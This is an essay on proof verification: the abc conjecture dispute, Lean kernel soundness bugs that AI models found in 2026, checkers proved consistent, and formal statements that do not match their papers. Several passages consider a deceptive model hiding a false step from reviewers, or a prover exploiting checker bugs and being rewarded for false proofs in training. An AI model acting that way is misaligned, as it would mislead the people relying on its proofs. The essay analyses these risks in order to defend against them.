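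One person on Flyspeck produced about 25,000 lines per work-year, or 500 a week, so Urban's project was about 130 times as fast. In March, Math Inc. formalized the solution to the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions. The first version had about 500,000 lines, as many as Flyspeck, and pruning later reduced it to 200,000. By September, Anthropic had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days.

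These comparisons exaggerate how much of the saving is due to AI. Lines are a poor measure of work when more than half of them may be unnecessary, and a short project can still use a lot of computing power. Flyspeck's members also had to revise the proof, build libraries of basic geometry and calculus, and invent methods for checking the calculations. A project in Lean today can start from a library of nearly 300,000 theorems. Even so, formal proof now takes so much less labour that it no longer makes sense to wait until refereeing has stalled before starting one, as Hales did. He then needed 11 years to finish it. For many new results, authors could now produce the formal proof first, and referees could spend their time on the definitions, the statement and whether the result is interesting.

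### Why "no error found" is weak evidence

De Millo and colleagues tell a story about two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who published contradictory results. At least one proof had to be wrong, but when the groups exchanged proofs, neither could find a mistake in the other's, despite having every reason to look for one. The Japanese group began to doubt its own result only after a third group produced a proof that agreed with the American result.

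These reviewers were motivated experts who knew there was probably an error to find. Someone reviewing a long argument from an AI model will often have none of these advantages. If they report no errors, the value of that report depends on how likely they were to find an error if there was one.

Suppose that half of a model's arguments contain a fatal error, and that a reviewer catches 90 per cent of such errors in short arguments but only 30 per cent in long ones. If the reviewer finds no fatal error in a short argument, the chance that it contains one falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. For a long argument, it falls only to about 41 per cent. More reviewers help if they check different parts, but much less if they all skip the same tedious part, as the Kepler referees seem to have done with the Java code.

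Random sampling doesn't solve the problem either. It worked for the robust tasks that Chen and colleagues studied, where a few wrong judgements can't change the answer, but one false step can invalidate a proof. A reviewer who checks a random half of the steps will miss a single false step half the time. A deceptive model could also put the false step where reviewers are most likely to skim.

A reviewer of long model reasoning should therefore report which steps they checked and how closely, as the Kepler referees partly did. Those relying on the review could also plant known errors in similar arguments and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer misses most of them, their finding no errors in the original argument is only weak evidence that it is correct.

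## The abc conjecture: a dispute over one step that human review did not settle

Unlike the Kepler referees, critics of a claimed proof of the abc conjecture object to one particular step. They have objected since 2018, and the proof's author still insists that the step works.

The conjecture is about sums a + b = c, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers with no common factor. Multiplying together the different primes that divide any of the three numbers gives a number d, which is usually larger than c. In 5 + 16 = 21, for example, d is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. But d can be smaller than c if the numbers are divisible by high powers of small primes. The sum 3 + 125 = 128 is 3 + 5³ = 2⁷, so d is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30.

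Infinitely many sums have c larger than d, including all those of the form 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ. Here 9ⁿ − 1 is always divisible by 8, but d includes only one factor of 2 and one of 3, so d is less than three-quarters of c. David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé conjectured in 1985 that c is rarely much larger than d. *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (O'Neil, 2012) gives the exact version, which is that for every ε greater than 0, only finitely many sums have c > d^(1+ε).

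If true, the conjecture would have large consequences. For example, it would get most of the way to Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Suppose that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, with n at least 4 and no common factor. Then d is at most xyz, which is less than z³, while c is at least z⁴. So c is larger than d^(4/3), and the conjecture allows only finitely many such sums.

### Four papers and a visit to Kyoto

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, released four long papers in which he claimed to prove the conjecture. They use his own theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which has so much new vocabulary that few number theorists could follow it. In November O'Neil argued that an argument is a proof only if it convinces other mathematicians, and that convincing them was Mochizuki's job. Workshops in 2015 and 2016 did not convince them, according to *Easy as abc*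 (2022).

A 2018 *Quanta Magazine* article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture*, described the resulting stalemate. One supporter counted between 12 and 18 mathematicians who had studied the proof in depth and believed it. But Brian Conrad of Stanford knew of nobody outside "Mochizuki's orbit" who would vouch for it, even off the record. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago wrote that mathematicians were reluctant to call the argument wrong because they couldn't point to a definite error.

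In March 2018 two German number theorists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, went to Kyoto to discuss Mochizuki's claimed proof with him. Mochizuki lists five days of meetings in *Report on Discussions, Held During the Period March 15 – 20, 2018* (2019). In *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018), Scholze and Stix concluded that "there is no proof" and placed the problem near the end of the argument for Corollary 3.12, in Mochizuki's third paper.

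### What the disputed step has to achieve

Mochizuki's argument replaces each sum with an elliptic curve, a type of cubic equation, and tries to limit a number, s, that measures the size of the curve. The theory sets up two copies of the same mathematical structure. One contains a family of objects with sizes s, 4s, 9s and so on, and the other contains a single object of size s. A link between the copies matches the family with the single object.

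Corollary 3.12 then compares the two. In Scholze and Stix's account, the comparison comes down to roughly

−s ≤ A − ms

where m is the average of the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on, and A depends on the primes involved rather than on s. If the family has only two members, m is 2.5. The inequality then gives 1.5s ≤ A, so s can be at most two-thirds of A. This is the kind of limit that the abc conjecture needs. Without the squares, m would be 1 and the inequality would be −s ≤ A − s. That simplifies to 0 ≤ A, which provides no information about s.

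So the proof depends on whether the squares remain after the comparison, and Scholze and Stix argue that they don't. The sizes belong to several separate copies of the number line, and comparing them requires a conversion rate between each copy and the next. If all the rates are 1, they are consistent, but the squares disappear. If the squares are built into the rates, as Mochizuki wanted, converting a number all the way round the diagram of copies multiplies it by one of the squares, as if changing pounds into euros, then dollars, then back into pounds quadrupled your money.

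They locate the error in a single sentence, which starts "If one interprets the above discussion in terms of the notation" and ends with the inequality.

### Mochizuki's reply

On the last day in Kyoto, Mochizuki answered that the rates do agree, up to a "blurring" that the theory allows. Scholze and Stix replied in their note that the blurring would have to be about as large as the squares, which would make the inequality useless.

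Mochizuki has since maintained that his critics misunderstand the theory because they treat the two copies as one. In *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* (Mochizuki, 2021), he calls these critics the "redundant copies school". *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) gives a simple illustration of why the copies matter. Take two copies of the whole numbers and match each x in one with a power of x in the other, such as x². This respects multiplication, because 2 × 3 = 6 becomes 4 × 9 = 36. But it doesn't respect addition, because 2 + 3 = 5 would become 4 + 9 = 25. This leads to a contradiction only if someone merges the copies, which amounts to claiming that x equals x².

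The theory then needs a description that fits both copies with only a small error. Such descriptions exist in simpler settings. For any two whole numbers, cubing their sum gives the same result as adding their cubes, if you ignore multiples of 3. For example, (2 + 3)³ is 125 and 2³ + 3³ is 35, and they differ by 90, which is a multiple of 3. According to Mochizuki, IUT does something similar for elliptic curves, showing that a curve's size equals N times itself, up to a small error, where N is large. A number can be that close to N times itself only if it is small, so this limits the curve's size.

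Both sides seem to agree on what the step would accomplish, but they disagree about whether the discrepancy is small. Scholze and Stix concede that their account involves "radical simplifications", which could remove something essential. They answer that Mochizuki accepted some of these simplifications in Kyoto and couldn't convincingly explain why the others weren't allowed. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on their report of a conversation that Mochizuki remembers differently.

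James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, came to share their concerns. In a comment on *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (Woit, 2025), Boyd compares the separate copies to running the two halves of a faulty line of code on different computers, so that neither computer displays an error message. Boyd still hopes other mathematicians will find uses for some of the techniques in the papers.

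### Publication without agreement

The journal of Mochizuki's institute accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor, although the institute said he took no part in the decision. Woit (2020), in *Latest on abc*, called it unheard of for a major journal to publish a proof of an important result while experts publicly maintained that it was flawed. Scholze said his judgement hadn't changed. The referees had presumably accepted Corollary 3.12, but journals keep referees' reports confidential, so publication gave sceptics no new argument to examine.

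Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, believes both sides are wrong. Joshi (2024) announced that he had completed the proof, in a paper marked as work in progress. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (Joshi, 2025), he argues that Mochizuki never properly established that there are two or more different structures to compare, and that Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that there can't be. Mochizuki and Scholze both reject Joshi's work. Woit reports that every expert he asked was pessimistic about it, and he hopes a reputable journal will find referees to go through it carefully.

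### Fifteen years with a counterexample

Something similar happened to a much more widely trusted mathematician, which suggests that Mochizuki's personality and the strangeness of his theory don't fully explain the deadlock. In 1991 Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won a Fields Medal, published a paper with Mikhail Kapranov about representing shapes by algebraic structures. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a counterexample to its main theorem. Voevodsky recalled in a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, that he and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Simpson couldn't identify the faulty step in their proof, so the mistake might have been in the counterexample. Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until the autumn of 2013.

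By then Voevodsky had been using proof assistants for years, mainly because of a different error. While lecturing around 1999, he discovered that a key lemma in one of his papers from 1993 was false. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars and built on it without noticing the error. A weaker lemma turned out to be enough, but the episode frightened him. He concluded that mathematicians rarely check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be right. He spent much of the rest of his career developing foundations for mathematics that would make proofs easier to check by computer.

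A proof assistant would probably have ended the dispute with Simpson much sooner. Unless its logic is inconsistent, a sound checker can't accept both a theorem and a counterexample to it. Anyone who tried to formalize both arguments would have got stuck at a specific line in one of them.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020, in a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, Scholze challenged people to formalize one of his own theorems. He and Dustin Clausen had proved a result about "liquid" vector spaces, part of their plan to rebuild the foundations of mathematical analysis. Scholze thought it might be his most important theorem, but the proof had taken him much of 2019, and he suspected that nobody else had gone through the details. He admitted that he still had small doubts.

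Johan Commelin led a group of volunteers who took up the challenge in Lean. They soon found that most of Scholze's doubts concerned one technical statement, on which the rest of the proof depended. When they got stuck on a step, they asked Scholze, who explained it in more detail or revised it until they could write it in Lean. They finished the technical statement in May 2021, and Scholze announced that the part he had been unsure about was correct. They finished the full theorem in July 2022.

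The proof needed only small repairs. One concerned a quantity defined as the greatest lower bound of a set of sizes. The written proof did not cover the case where no member of the set reaches the bound, just as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on get as close to 0 as you like without reaching it. A minor change fixed this. Scholze said this oversight was exactly the kind he had worried about, since the estimates in the proof left little room for error.

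The experiment had some advantages that a check of IUT would lack. The author wanted the proof checked and answered questions, and nobody disputed what the theorem meant. The experiment also shows that a demand for more detail isn't an accusation of error, because here the author turned out to be right.

### How much of IUT is in Lean

Two groups are now trying to formalize Mochizuki's argument. His own has a plan with five stages, which Mochizuki set out in April 2026:

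| Stage | What it covers | Progress by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deriving Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11 | Early "skeletal" code, unreleased |
| 2 | Proving Theorem 3.11 from the first two papers | Next priority |
| 3 | Proving the first two papers' results from earlier work | Later |
| 4 | The earlier work, from 1995 to 2015 | Long-term goal |
| 5 | The numerical estimates that lead to abc | Long-term goal |

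Mochizuki considers the logic of the theory simple and values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it. He says the skeletal code has already conveyed the last part of the argument to Lean experts who knew little about IUT.

That code starts from an intermediate statement called "3.11.5", which doesn't appear in the original papers, and derives Corollary 3.12 from it. Lean will accept such a derivation if the starting statement is strong enough, even if that statement is false. The disputed comparison could therefore now be assumed in 3.11.5 or built into the definitions. Mochizuki himself writes that Stage 1, properly understood, just shows that the real interest is in Stage 2. But if he releases the code, critics will at least be able to see exactly what he is assuming.

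The other effort is Project LANA, based at ZEN University in Japan and led by Fumiharu Kato. It is also building a Lean library for anabelian geometry, the field from which IUT grew. In July 2026, nearly two years after its full launch, the project was still suspending judgement. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many members still found the derivation of Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11 unclear. The papers don't explain why two ways of calculating the size of the single object should be equivalent. The project says this could be a gap in the proof or in its members' understanding, and it has not yet translated the contested points into Lean.

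This is stronger evidence against the written proof than another hostile review would be, because LANA's members want to formalize the theory and have been in regular contact with Mochizuki. They still got stuck at the step that Scholze and Stix singled out eight years earlier. That doesn't prove that the step is false, but after that much effort a reader should be able to see why it follows.

### What a proof assistant can't settle

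In a comment on Woit's post, the mathematician Timothy Chow explains why Lean may not end the dispute. If Mochizuki is right, somebody who understands his argument can formalize it, and a complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture would make the dispute about copies and labels irrelevant. But if he is wrong, no formal proof can show that he lacks a proof, because he could blame a failed attempt on the people who made it or on Lean. Only a disproof of the conjecture itself would refute him, and Chow doubts that anybody believes one exists.

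Somebody else may settle the conjecture first. In December 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a few weeks earlier, announced a list of further results obtained with Claude and an unnamed colleague. The list includes a general form of the abc conjecture, according to *Levent Alpöge* (Hunt, 2026). The release consists of 41 Lean files that state the results but have "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, in place of each proof. If complete proofs follow and Lean accepts them, mathematicians will know that the conjecture is true, but still not whether Corollary 3.12 is.

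### Expanding a step on demand

Mochizuki has written several long reports in response to his critics, but more explanation is not the same as a more detailed proof. *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* (Mochizuki, 2025) still devotes a section to their "misunderstandings". A proof assistant such as Lean would require him to break the disputed sentence into smaller steps until each one followed by a fixed rule. If he couldn't, Lean would display the statement left to prove and the assumptions available for proving it, and both sides could then argue about that statement.

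People who check a model's reasoning can ask for the same thing. They should be able to choose any step, have the model break it into smaller ones, and repeat this with the smaller steps until they reach ones that they or a program can judge. The original claim and its definitions have to stay fixed throughout, or the model could hide the difficulty in a new assumption. The checker also has to choose which steps to expand, because the model could otherwise produce endless detail about the easy ones.

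If the model can't expand a step, its answer may still be correct, but the checker should treat it as unproved. A good reputation shouldn't change that. Mochizuki was a respected mathematician before 2012, and Voevodsky's reputation helped keep a false lemma accepted for years. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good reason to take the 41 new statements seriously, but not to accept them before anyone has seen the proofs.

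## The Lean kernel bugs of 2026: what happens when the checker is wrong

A Lean proof of the abc conjecture would settle the matter only if Lean checked it correctly. Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, in its release history. But in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two in the current version's kernel within a week. People found both with help from AI models, and further AI searches soon found more.

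### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a simple procedure. Start with any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Then repeat. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and extensive testing has found no exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and it passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the problem. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the developers had a fix ready within an hour. They released it the same day.

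Lean's kernel did not check one part of certain data-type definitions, so a malformed expression there could be used to prove any statement. nanoda did check that part, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old and lacked a different check, so it wrongly accepted the expression the disproof had there. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug and a fix was available, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

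Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that models strong enough to find such faults had only just become available, which would explain why two were found at the same time.

People were unlikely to trigger the kernel bug by accident, because ordinary Lean code first goes through the elaborator, a program that turns it into proof terms and would have rejected the malformed expression. The disproof bypassed the elaborator by sending its definition straight to the kernel. Some people proposed restricting code that can do this. De Moura called the idea misguided, because the elaborator was never part of the trusted base and an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad input from any source.

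The other July bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was less serious. Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 explain that an attacker could use it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in more direct ways. Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs that might be dishonest. Because comparator checks an exported copy of the proof, Hulin's bug didn't affect it, though the Collatz bug did.

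### What the AI searches found

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel for more mistakes, using a model specialized in cybersecurity. The search led to six fixes, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all six problems.

The total of six makes the kernel look worse than it was. Lean's August 2026 release notes describe three of the bugs as soundness problems and one as a possible soundness problem. The other two were not known to allow a false proof. Only one of the six could have let a false proof past comparator, and only if the user didn't also run a checker such as nanoda.

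De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August. Lean's September 2026 release notes then listed three more ways to prove a contradiction, all of which Selsam had found with OpenAI's internal models:

| Source of the fault | What happened with other checkers |
|---|---|
| The kernel's record of which expressions it had found equal | nanoda rejected both exploits |
| A test that returned "no" when it should have rejected the input | nanoda also accepted the false proof, but the developers believe lean4lean doesn't have the fault |
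| Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for Lean programs | Checkers that don't use the runtime were unaffected |

nanoda is a Rust program and doesn't use Lean's runtime, so it would have stopped eight of the nine problems from the two searches. The ninth is more worrying than the Collatz disproof in one respect. An attacker wouldn't have needed to find a separate fault in each checker, because one false proof worked on both.

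### Is a second checker worth having?

Lean's June 2026 presentation gives the usual argument for having several independent kernels, that disagreements between them reveal hidden bugs. Two days after the Collatz fix, Paulson (2026) replied in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing proof terms for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first one breaks down that the spare doesn't work either.

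The six problems that nanoda caught are a good answer to this, although they came from a deliberate search. None was a false theorem that somebody had relied on, so Paulson could still say that no second checker has ever saved the day. But a user deciding whether to run a second checker wants to know whether it would stop a false proof, and nanoda usually would have stopped one.

Paulson's other criticism, that systems with proof terms put too much in the kernel, is harder to answer. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for very general data-type definitions. Isabelle's developers instead constructed such types from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a false theorem. Paulson likens this work to breaking rocks and can see why developers avoid it. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern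 is soundness. The Collatz bug was in the kind of built-in rule he objects to. Breitner always found the theory behind that rule plausible, but agrees that the code for it involves messy bookkeeping where bugs are more likely.

How much a second checker helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the first one's. If two checkers each accept one false proof in a thousand and their errors are independent, a false proof will get past both about one time in a million. Independence is a reasonable assumption for honest mistakes, because someone who makes a mistake in a proof hasn't chosen it to suit either checker.

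A prover that looks for faults, rather than submitting false proofs at random, can combine a fault in one checker with an unrelated fault in the other. Its success therefore depends on whether each checker has any fault it can use. If each has a 50 per cent chance of having one, the chance that both do is 25 per cent, even though the faults are independent. The prover must also fit the two faults into one proof, which isn't always possible. Lean's notice of 28 July 2026 attributes the success of the Collatz disproof partly to the kind of bug in the kernel. Since the kernel never checked the expression, it could contain whatever would get the proof past nanoda.

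Sometimes the errors aren't independent. lean4lean, Carneiro's checker, had the same fault as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied the kernel's handling of these definitions. Running both checkers would have given no extra protection against that bug. Checkers can also share the software they run on. Any checker written in Lean, for example, uses Lean's runtime. Lean now also requires a recent version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could lead to false results in rare cases.

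Some invalid proofs also seem to be difficult for many checkers, even checkers that have little in common. Lean's Kernel Arena, a public website, tests checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. In late November 2026 it had 36 checkers, including ones written in COBOL, Fortran and x86-64 assembly language. Twenty-seven accepted none of the invalid proofs, though some of these declined to judge many of them. Of the nine that accepted at least one, six accepted the same one. Judging by their names, those six include two pairs of variants of the same program, so four separate programs made the same mistake. This is unlikely to be chance, because none of the nine accepted more than six invalid proofs.

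The Arena lets developers plant known errors and see which checkers catch them. A perfect score shows only that a checker handles the errors people have thought of. Lean's developers added a test for the Collatz bug when they fixed it, but no such test existed on 25 July.

### Justifying every step in set theory

Breitner wanted a checker that would accept only valid proofs. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he describes his first attempt, which he began on 30 July by explaining the idea to Claude. He planned to modify nanoda so that it justified everything it did in set theory, a simpler logic.

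In this approach, each Lean type stands for a set and each expression for a mathematical object. If the checker simplifies 2 + 2 to 4, it must prove in set theory that the two expressions stand for the same object. If it concludes that 4 is a natural number, it must prove that 4 stands for a member of the set of natural numbers. A small kernel in the style of Milner's LCF allows only valid steps in these proofs, so a bug elsewhere in the checker could not make it accept a bad proof.

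After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, but Breitner concluded that it would never be efficient enough. The set-theoretic statements were sometimes very large, and the program had to build them and pass them around at every step.

It also had to repeat checks that an ordinary checker can skip. Suppose an expression applies a function f to an input a, and the checker has already established that the result is a number. Lean's typing rules allow the expression only if a is a permissible input for f, so an ordinary checker doesn't need to check a again. In many versions of set theory, f(a) can be a number even when a isn't a permissible input, because they define f(a) as the empty set in that case and also use the empty set to represent 0. Breitner's program therefore had to work out the types again before it could simplify the expression.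 He calls this extra work the "certification tax".

Breitner eventually abandoned this checker for a program that needed only one proof, as Gonthier had done for the four-colour theorem. For the checker, he had needed a way to construct Lean's complicated data types from simpler ones and prove that their rules hold. He turned this into a separate tool, lean-inductive-models, which can build any such type from five basic ones. This is close to what Paulson wanted, although the tool works alongside the official kernel and doesn't make it smaller. The tool also caught both exploits of the September fault in the kernel's record of equal expressions.

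### con-leche, a checker proved consistent

Lean's October release included a checker called con-leche. Claude wrote the program and a proof that it is consistent, under heavy supervision from Breitner, as de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026).

The proof shows that if con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, that collection has a model in set theory. This means that every type can be interpreted as a set and every expression as a member of its type's set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, and a proof of it would have to be a member of that set. Since the empty set has no members, con-leche can't accept a proof of a contradiction. This rules out bugs like the one behind the Collatz disproof.

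The guarantee depends on several assumptions, including that the set theory behind the model is consistent. The model follows work by Carneiro, who proved Lean's logic consistent by assuming the standard axioms of set theory and the existence of certain extremely large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, by another of Gödel's theorems, a consistent system as strong as Lean can't prove its own consistency.

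Another assumption is that the official Lean kernel was right to accept the proof about con-leche. Bugs in that kernel were the reason for writing con-leche, but the kernel only has to be right about this one proof, and other checkers can test the proof too. The Arena's tests include an export of con-leche's own code, and nanoda accepts it. So does con-leche, but that is much weaker evidence, because a faulty checker might also accept its own code.

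The proof is about con-leche's code, so users must also trust Lean's compiler and runtime. To reduce this risk, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could make con-leche accept a false proof, but Rust's compiler and runtime are very unlikely to have the same bug, so running both checkers gives good protection against such bugs. Running both doesn't help if the set theory is inconsistent or the official kernel accepted a faulty proof about con-leche, because con-ron's guarantee also depends on that theory and that proof.

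Unlike Breitner's first attempt, con-leche does no extra work to justify each step. De Moura reports that it checked all of Mathlib with 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. By late November the Arena's figures were even better. They are processor times for a single thread, calculated from the number of instructions each checker used:

| Checker | Language | Consistency proof | Time to check Mathlib (minutes) |
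|---|---|---|---|
| con-ron | Rust | through con-leche | 9.6 |
| nanoda | Rust | none | 16.0 |
| con-leche | Lean | complete | 17.0 |
| Official kernel | C++ | none | 33.7 |
| lean4lean | Lean | unfinished | 40.3 |

The fastest checker in the Arena, nano-lean, took just over a minute, so con-leche is much slower than a checker can be. Con-leche also declined nine of the Arena's 247 main tests, including a large library called cedar, which the official kernel accepts. Declining valid proofs makes con-leche less complete but does not make it unsound.

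In August the proof for lean4lean didn't yet cover the definitions behind the Collatz bug. De Moura says anyone who tried to finish that part would have found the fault. In October he expected the whole proof to be complete within months. Because lean4lean closely follows the official kernel's design, it was a poor safeguard against the Collatz bug, but a complete proof would be good evidence that the official design is sound too, though not that the C++ code is free of mistakes.

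Lean users can now recheck a project with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and the official kernel by running one command in "paranoid" mode. De Moura warns that this won't scale to the largest projects. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines, another project has more than 50 million, and some people are planning libraries of over a billion. He wants a more compact export format and checkers that can recheck only the parts that have changed.

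### Would a model cheat without being asked?

Once AI models began to write long Lean proofs, some people worried that a model might look for a bug in the kernel because that was easier than proving the theorem. As of December 2026, the only cases Breitner knew of were those where someone had asked the model to do it and "publicity stunts" that made the model look sneaky. On this view, the bugs of 2026 show that models have become good at finding faults, but not that they use those faults to deceive people.

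Lean's developers nevertheless design their tools to withstand malicious proofs. According to the September release notes, the latest faults matter for proofs from an untrusted source, but not for projects that only check their own code. An unreviewed AI-written proof should count as untrusted, even if the person who asked for it is honest. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, people need to run some tests on AI-generated Lean code before they rely on it.

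Both positions are reasonable, since Breitner is describing what models have done and the developers are preparing for what they might do. But the lack of known cases is only partly reassuring, because a false proof of a minor lemma that everyone expects to be true might not attract attention the way a disproof of the Collatz conjecture would.

People can look for such cases by rechecking old proofs whenever someone fixes a bug, since the corrected checker should reject any proof that depended on it. Later proofs can go through several checkers from the start. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, passed con-leche, con-ron and several others, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

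### Re-examining the checker when the prover improves

Breitner says that using several checkers had worked well for years, with very few serious bugs. In 2026, AI models got better at finding bugs. A checker's long record of reliability mostly shows how it handles honest mistakes, because until then few people had both the skill and a reason to attack it.

Anyone who uses a checker to judge a model's reasoning should therefore retest the checker whenever the model becomes much more capable. They could give the checker's source code to another model that is at least as capable and ask it to get a false claim accepted, much as Selsam did with Lean. A failed attempt is some evidence that the checker is safe to use with the new model, but little evidence that it will be safe with the next one.

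This matters most if the checker's verdicts also serve as rewards in training. Suppose one attempt in a million gets a false proof accepted by luck. A training run with ten million attempts would reward this about ten times, and each reward would make the model more likely to do it again. Developers should keep the accepted proofs so that, if they find a fault in the checker, they can recheck them and see which rewards went to false proofs.

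## OpenAI's mathematics papers: whether the formal statement says what was meant

Even a bug-free kernel confirms only the formal statement it receives, which may not be the theorem in the paper. This became a practical problem on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. OpenAI also supplied Lean versions of "many" of the proofs and promised more.

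Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November Kevin Buzzard wrote on the Xena blog that around 45 per cent came with some Lean code. He also reported that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13 per cent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

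One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, in every case, including every dimension. The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement, but it is not the conjecture. Anyone who heard only that Lean had accepted the code could easily think Lean had confirmed the whole paper.

OpenAI never said that the code always covered the main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were finished. The code is still useful evidence where it states the right theorem. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

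### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

A formal statement can also be wrong in a way that is easy to overlook. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number of at least 3. Buzzard gives a short Lean version, which says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean compiles this statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0ⁿ + 0ⁿ = 0ⁿ when n ≥ 3.

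But Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. Excluding that one case wouldn't be enough, because a = 0 and b = c = 1 gives 0 + 1 = 1. A correct version has to require that a and b are positive.

People would soon notice this particular mistake, because a false statement has no proof for Lean to accept. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous, since the prover may succeed and nobody would have a reason to recheck the statement.

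### Statements that run to thousands of lines

Buzzard's example is a couple of lines long, and someone who knows Lean can spot the error at once. The formal statements of some major results are nearly as easy to read. One of OpenAI's papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Its Lean statement is nine lines long because Mathlib already defines the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues think it would be hard to rig.

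A statement becomes much longer if Mathlib lacks the definitions it needs. Google DeepMind maintains a collection of conjectures stated in Lean, and by November someone had proposed an entry for the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. The entry relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, even though it did not attempt a proof.

The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company used dozens of AI agents to formalize it in 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines, and Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that matter. These include the definitions of the sporadic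 groups, which fit none of the theorem's infinite families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

According to Buzzard, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If the definition of one sporadic group accidentally described a different group, the real one would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Axiom could not have proved it. But the proof wouldn't reveal a definition that was too loose and also included groups that don't belong on the list.

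A reader can test for that kind of error by asking for proofs of simple consequences of a definition. For example, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a reader could ask for a formal proof that the group in Axiom's code does too. In their work on the Kepler conjecture, Hales's team similarly proved that π, as they had defined it, had the expected properties.

### Four questions and four checks

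The questions that Buzzard posted shortly before the Riemann proof came out are, in full:

1. Does the Lean statement mean the same as the informal one?
2. Does the code compile? Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.
3. Does the code prove the theorem it states?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in the official kernel?

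Software can do most of the work for the last three. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of checks, each stricter than the one before:

| Check | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Blue tick marks in the editor | An incomplete proof of the theorem itself |
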